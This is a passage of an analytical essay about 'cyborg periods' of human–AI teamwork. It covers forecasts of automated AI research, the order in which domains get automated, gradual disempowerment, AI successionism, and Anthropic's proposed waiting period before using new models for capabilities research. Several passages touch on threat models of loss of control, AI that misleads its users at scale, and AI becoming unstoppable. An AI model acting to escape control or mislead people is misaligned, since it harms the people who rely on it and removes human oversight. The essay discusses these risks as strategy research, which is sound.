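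### How long might it last?

Chan and colleagues quote several heads of AI companies on automation. Sam Altman of OpenAI expects an automated AI researcher by 2028. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in 2025 that one was "a few years away". Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote in 2026 that some of the strongest engineers he has met now hand over almost all their coding to AI. None of the three says in these remarks how long people will keep improving the results.

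Kulveit and Hadshar placed programming in its cyborg period in early 2023, but the period may have begun as late as the end of 2025, when METR's trials showed the first signs of a speedup. If Altman's automated researcher ends the period in 2028, it will have lasted roughly two to five years. In chess, human-computer teams stayed ahead for at least ten years after Kasparov's defeat. Programming's cyborg period would continue past 2028 if an automated researcher still did better with a human supervisor, as it might.

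Some people expect a faster change. Benjamin Todd, quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), extrapolated Anthropic's automation data and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors.) The extrapolation uses a short run of data, and the last tasks to automate may be the hardest. Chan and colleagues expect human work to become more valuable before full automation, because progress would depend on the few things AI still cannot do. Anthropic wrote in June that recursive self-improvement is not inevitable but could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for.

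### The advice to practise

Kulveit and Hadshar thought that cyborg periods could be short, though not inevitably, and that the most important work on reducing existential risk would likely happen during them. They therefore advised people in every strategically important domain, including coordination and persuasion, to learn to work in human–AI teams before these periods begin, in sub-domains where automation is already advanced.

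Kulveit and Hadshar write that even a team of one person and one AI system needs a good understanding of what the AI does well and badly, and new ways of dividing up the thinking. This requires specialised workflows, good interfaces and sometimes changes to the AI itself.

Their example of such practice was Nicholas Kees and Janus's *Cyborgism* (2023), a proposal from the same month for speeding up alignment research. Kees and Janus wanted to avoid building autonomous research assistants. They argued that language models lacked several things a dangerous agent would need, such as steady goals and the ability to keep to a long line of thought. They thought people should supply these, because building them into the models would bring the danger closer.

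Kees and Janus's main tool was Loom, an interface that displays a model's possible continuations of a text as a branching tree. The user drops off-topic branches, follows promising ones and gradually learns how the model behaves. Kees and Janus preferred base models, which are trained only to predict text, because further training a model to be a helpful assistant narrows what it can produce. They hoped to train alignment researchers to work this way.

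AI companies instead built agents. Anthropic's staff now give Claude whole tasks, and choosing among continuations of a paragraph is mostly useful with models that tend to become incoherent. People who spent 2023 mastering Loom may have learned something lasting about language models, but much of the technique is now out of date.

*Building AI Research Fleets*, a LessWrong post from January 2025 that lists *Cyborg Periods* as further reading, extends the advice in a form less tied to any one model. It argues that research organisations face an "institutional overhang", in which AI is already more capable than they know how to use. The post compares the coming change in research to the rise of factories, which broke craftsmen's work into steps for an assembly line instead of building mechanical craftsmen. It predicts that researchers will become managers of many specialised agents, which will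 come to them for guidance. It recommends that safety researchers spend time each week automating their own work, keep thorough documentation that AI can draw on, and put someone in charge of automation. It also warns them against AI "slop" and against planning too far ahead in theory.

One reader of the post thought much early practice would be unnecessary because safety researchers would learn most of what they need from people who automate other research, but still wanted some hands-on experience and infrastructure. Another thought "fleets" assumed one particular design, when much automation consists of ordinary tools and scripts.

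The larger objection is that skills like these keep going out of date as models improve. A programmer from METR's first trial gives a small example in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*. He had lost time repeatedly fixing the same minor faults in AI-written code, which he could largely have avoided by storing standing instructions. Cursor later made such instructions easier to store and began trying to learn them automatically, so the skill was becoming a feature of the software.

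METR's trials can't be used to determine how much practice with AI helps programmers. The original group of 16 were 19% slower with AI, and the ten who returned were later 18% faster, but by then they had better tools as well as more experience. The returning programmers also seemed to gain more than the newcomers, 18% against 4%, but these estimates are far too uncertain to attribute the difference to practice.

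The objection is strongest against knowledge of a particular model's mistakes, which has to be learned again with each new model. Unfortunately, teams also need this knowledge most, since the experiments on human–AI teams suggest that people do badly when they can't tell when to trust the AI. Good documentation and automatic tests should last longer, because they help whichever model comes next. One reader of *Building AI Research Fleets* suggested a division of labour along these lines, in which people write the specifications and tests and AI writes the code.

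Working with AI can also weaken the expertise that makes a person useful to the team. Chan and colleagues warn that researchers who stop doing hands-on work may lose the detailed understanding they need to spot errors. A programmer preparing for the rest of the cyborg period would therefore do well to keep writing some code without AI, though many of METR's participants would rather not.

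## Which domain changes first, and what that means for strategy

The main strategic claim of *Cyborg Periods* is that automating AI research before diplomacy could leave the world in a very different position from automating diplomacy first. The order matters because domains influence one another, so the first to change affects the conditions under which the others change. For example, automated persuasion could redirect research, and automated research could give persuaders better tools.

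Kulveit and Hadshar infer that there may be several routes to safety, and name two. AI could improve human coordination faster than it increases power, so people can agree on limits before they need them. Or AI could speed up alignment research more than it speeds up AI research, so the means of controlling powerful systems exist before the systems do.

Different orders of transition may well lead to different worlds, but it doesn't follow that more than one of those worlds is safe, or that any is. Still, if even one order is much safer than the rest, it is worth knowing which.

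### Two possible orders

Kulveit and Hadshar illustrate the point with two vignettes. In one, cultural evolution and AI research change first, and the range of ideas a society will entertain widens quickly and in unexpected directions. Stronger ideologies might lead governments to regulate AI laboratories heavily or nationalise them. Concern about whether AI systems are sentient might become a major driver of AI research. Or an ideology might emerge that treats handing power to AI as virtuous.

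One reader replied that in the near term people would worry less about sentience than about what nations and large organisations do with AI. So far this looks about right. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, lists the serious risks as loss of control over AI systems, their misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and economic disruption.

In the other vignette, coordination and manufacturing progress faster than other domains. People could then use fairly narrow AI systems to bargain over how much power AI should have in politics and the economy. A "dominant coalition" might become strong enough to enforce safety on everyone else.

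This is the more hopeful vignette, but a lot depends on who is in the coalition. Tools that help governments agree on limits to AI could also help companies fix prices. A coalition that can stop anyone in the world from building dangerous AI can probably stop people from doing many other things.

A diagram in the post compares three trajectories. In A and B, AI takes over coordination more quickly than AI research, and in C it takes over AI research more quickly. The domain that AI takes over more quickly isn't necessarily the one it takes over first. For example, if AI's share of coordination work rises from 10% to 40% in a year while its share of AI research rises from 50% to 70%, coordination has changed faster, but AI still does a much larger share of AI research. Safety depends on whether coordination becomes good enough before AI research becomes dangerous, and comparing speeds isn't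 enough to determine that.

Kulveit and Hadshar tentatively conclude that speeding up automation in some domains relative to others could be very valuable. They recognise this as a case of differential technological development, the older idea of advancing protective technologies ahead of dangerous ones. They also suggest that people should become very good at correcting course, because they think nobody is likely to predict the path accurately.

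These conclusions are in some tension, because choosing what to speed up requires predicting its effects. The tension is mild for a technology that would help on most paths, such as a better way to check whether countries are keeping an agreement. It is worse for cultural change, where the post's examples range from strict regulation of AI companies to surrendering power to AI.

### Why cyborg periods might be decisive

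The argument so far would hold even if no domain had a cyborg period. Kulveit and Hadshar add that these periods, however brief, could be pivotal. Human–AI teams can do more than people could before, so people have more influence over what happens next. People also have a better idea by then of what very advanced AI will look like. Companies and governments will probably make their key decisions about deploying AI during these periods. Once AI is clearly more powerful than people, it may be too late to change direction.

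Kulveit and Hadshar think this last claim holds for the world as a whole, but that for a single domain it depends on the order in which domains change. Chess entered its AI period without affecting who governs. If persuasion entered its AI period while people still ran everything else, people might find it much harder to agree on what to do next.

Greater capability also doesn't guarantee greater influence over the outcome. If AI doubles what both a regulator and the companies it regulates can do, the regulator is no better placed to control them. Kulveit and Hadshar accept that the extra power could do harm by widening inequalities between people or serving risky projects. They claim that these periods offer high leverage, which people could still use badly.

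Other people have identified roughly the same period by asking when human mistakes will stop mattering. Once AI gives good advice on every important decision, ignoring it would be as reckless as playing high-stakes chess without an engine. Until then, people will have to make hurried decisions in situations nobody has faced before, where AI advice may be weakest because there is so little feedback to learn from. AI may also learn to give good advice about gaining power, where success is easy to see, before it can help much with deciding which goals are worth having.

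The claim that it may be too late once an AI period begins holds only if people also lose the ability to decide what the AI is for. People who took AI's advice on everything might still choose the goals. Their wishes would then still matter, even though their incompetence would not, and they would keep control of a domain in which they were no longer useful.

### Would AI research carry everything else with it?

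A more serious objection is that only the transition in AI research matters. If AI can do AI research without people, each generation of AI can build a better one. Because this research improves AI in every domain, the resulting systems might soon overtake people at persuasion, coordination and everything else. The order of the remaining transitions would hardly matter, because people would have no time to act between them.

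The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, holds a view of this kind. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, it expects AI to enter a loop of self-improvement within two to ten years, ending with models so capable that arguments about what AI can't do become irrelevant. In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (2026), Nikola Jurkovic expects AI to automate much of AI research in 2027 and, unless someone slows it down, to reach superintelligence in perhaps early 2028. Jurkovic recommends that people without technical skills press companies and governments to slow or pause development within six to twelve months. That would leave little time to build better coordination tools.

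The strength of the objection depends on how long other domains take to follow AI research. Suppose that when AI takes over AI research, another domain still needs *r* years of AI progress at the pre-automation pace. If automation speeds up that progress by a factor of *s*, and building, testing and persuading people take a further *d* years that faster research doesn't shorten, then that domain's transition comes roughly *r*/*s* + *d* years after the one in AI research.

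Suppose that persuasion and manufacturing each need three more years of progress at the current pace, and that automating research makes progress ten times as fast. Persuasion needs almost no new equipment, so it would change less than four months after research is automated. If manufacturing also needs two years to build factories, it would change after 2.3 years, and a hundredfold speedup would still leave a delay of just over two years. The transitions in research and persuasion would therefore happen almost together. There would be time to act before manufacturing changed, unless AI also found a way to build factories much faster.

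Much of the disagreement about AI risk is about this sort of delay. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, suspects that many people who aren't very worried expect AGI soon but think it will transform the physical world slowly. She proposes measuring the speed of the change by how much progress fields such as batteries and robotics would make in each calendar year once AI could do all their scientists' intellectual work, counted in years of progress at the old human pace.

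So the objection is strong for work done mostly on computers, including persuasion and cybersecurity, but weaker where people have to build things or give their consent. It also applies only after AI has taken over AI research. Other domains can change before then, and Kulveit and Hadshar most want to influence those earlier changes. If Jurkovic's dates are right, the argument from order still holds, but there is very little time left to act on it.

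### Forethought's three paths

*The first type of transformative AI?* (2025), published by Forethought, the research organisation where Hadshar now works, examines the same question and compares three hypothetical paths. It doesn't mention *Cyborg Periods* in its text or notes, but it thanks Hadshar for comments and lists "cyborg teams outperforming humans in many industries" among possible early changes.

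| Path | What happens | What to do now |
|---|---|---|
| Silent intelligence explosion | AI changes little until a breakthrough suddenly leads to superintelligence | Prepare to automate safety research, and perhaps to coordinate a slowdown |
| Turbocharged economy | AI drives growth in many sectors, and research speeds up but still needs people; an intelligence explosion comes later | Learn to use huge amounts of automated thinking well, and plan for governments that can't keep up |
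| Epistemics first | AI becomes part of how people find information, make decisions and coordinate | Prepare ambitious plans for coordination, and guard against AI that misleads its users |

The last path is close to Kulveit and Hadshar's vignette about coordination, but adds that AI systems people rely on to understand the world could mislead them on a large scale. A society that coordinated well around false beliefs might be worse off than one that coordinated badly.

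Forethought treats planning only for AGI as a bet on the silent path, and sets out the best case for it. AI might progress too fast for anything else to change first. People who already worry about AI might also be able to do the most good on this path, because few others would be paying attention and the world would still look much as it does today.

Forethought finds neither reason convincing. Existing AI seems close to what many other transformations need, and technology rarely advances in large jumps. In the notes to a newsletter version, *Which type of transformative AI will come first?*, Forethought points out that about a billion people were using chatbots every week roughly three years after ChatGPT's launch. It thinks proposals for doing good on the silent path are often underwhelming, though it calls this a subjective judgement. It also thinks the path gets too much attention because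 it is easy to picture, but doesn't think that planning for it is clearly wrong.

The events of 2026 support only half of this reply. METR's finding that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast makes an early intelligence explosion more plausible, but it would hardly be silent. The United States and China have set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, and the head of a leading AI company is asking for legislation to slow the technology down. Expecting nobody else to pay attention is therefore no longer a reason to concentrate on the silent path.

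Forethought also offers a reason to work on the earliest transitions. Only people alive before those transitions can affect them, whereas people alive afterward can still work on the later ones, with much more help from AI. Kulveit and Hadshar, by contrast, expect the most important work to come during cyborg periods and advise people to prepare for it. The two recommendations largely agree for a domain about to enter its cyborg period, but they differ for someone deciding today whether to improve tools for group decisions or train for a crisis several years away.

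Forethought is more hopeful than Kulveit and Hadshar about predicting the order. It suggests looking at what each change requires technically, who is investing in it and how quickly people would adopt it, but admits that such forecasts are hard. One of its examples is a 1991 paper that argued for hypertext publishing, in which readers follow links between documents, yet predicted that it would be hard to reach as many readers as serious books do.

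### Doing more while mattering less

*Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Kulveit and several colleagues, complicates the idea that human influence is greatest in cyborg periods. It argues that people could lose control of their future without any AI seizing power. Economies and states have served human interests partly because they need people to work, pay taxes and fight. As AI replaces people in these roles, that reason to serve human interests weakens.

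The archive example from the definitions of the three periods shows how this could begin well before an AI period. At first, the palaeographer transcribes all 500 entries that the budget buys, so if she refuses to work, the archive gets nothing. In the cyborg period, she and the software together produce 8,460 entries, nearly seventeen times as many. But the software alone would produce 8,000, so she has lost most of her bargaining power, because her refusal would now reduce output by only about 5%.

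This example doesn't contradict Kulveit and Hadshar's claim about what people can achieve through human–AI teams, since the archive's director can do much more than before. But people who don't direct any AI may have had their greatest influence in the human period, when others needed their work. The best time for a society to secure rights that don't depend on people being useful may therefore be early in the cyborg period, or before it.

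This weakens the advice to become good at working with AI. One person can keep some influence by learning to direct AI well, but this doesn't help a population if the work needs only a few people to direct it.

Kulveit also returns to the ideology of ceding power in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025), which discusses the view that it would be good, or at least acceptable, for AI to replace humanity. He argues that such views may spread because the risks of AI are painful to think about, especially for people helping to build it. An idea that makes humanity's replacement seem noble or inevitable relieves that discomfort, so it can spread whether or not it is true.

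This explanation requires less automation than the vignette did, because people can invent and spread such an ideology themselves, and AI only has to cause the discomfort. This kind of cultural change could therefore come before AI writes most new ideas, and it could make a coalition to limit AI much harder to assemble. Comforting ideas are sometimes true, so the explanation doesn't show that successionism is wrong, but it gives people who find the view attractive a reason to check why they do.

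### A fourteen-day wait

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced a small attempt to slow AI research in particular. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed laws with "speed limits" on recursive self-improvement. Companies would have to wait, initially for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. A government agency could lengthen the wait.

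Anthropic is trying a shorter wait of its own. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on improving AI capabilities, according to a passage quoted in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). Amodei says that even a short wait stops a new model from immediately improving the next one and gives researchers more time to study the new one, in remarks that *Today's AI safety posts* (Reece, 2026) also quotes. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Anthropic may lengthen the wait over time.

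The wait applies only to new models, so capabilities research can continue with the previous one. Each wait therefore sets research back by much less than 14 days. If a new model would make research 20% faster, 14 days of work with the old model would take 11.7 days with the new one, so the delay is about 2.3 days. If the new model would double the speed of research, the delay is seven days. These delays add up over successive models, because each model arrives later than it otherwise would have.

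*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) and *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimate the total effect. (ASI is artificial superintelligence.) Lifland gives medians with wide uncertainty and assumes that the wait continues throughout the period of rapid progress.

| Length of wait | Delay until AI can do all AI research (Lifland) | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay until superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
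|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

The estimates agree fairly well, but both come from the AI Futures Project's modelling, so their agreement is weak confirmation. Häggström makes a simpler calculation. If six more generations of models lead to an AI that Anthropic can't stop, and all progress halts during each 14-day wait, the world gains 84 days. He considers this hopelessly inadequate and thinks the company should stop altogether.

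Anthropic has separately postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Lifland estimates that this delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Other research continues during this postponement, which happens only once, whereas the wait would apply to every new frontier model.

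Delaying AI research by a few weeks changes the order of transitions only if something else would otherwise have come slightly too late, and a delay that short adds little time to negotiate a treaty, for example.

The wait might do more for alignment research. As Amodei words it, the restriction applies to research on capabilities, so Anthropic's safety researchers could use each new model two weeks before its capabilities researchers do. This would be a small step along Kulveit and Hadshar's second route, on which alignment research moves faster than AI research. The advantage would depend on Anthropic telling the two kinds of research apart, which is difficult when a method that makes a model more reliable also makes it more capable. The wait also wouldn't slow down companies that don't adopt it.
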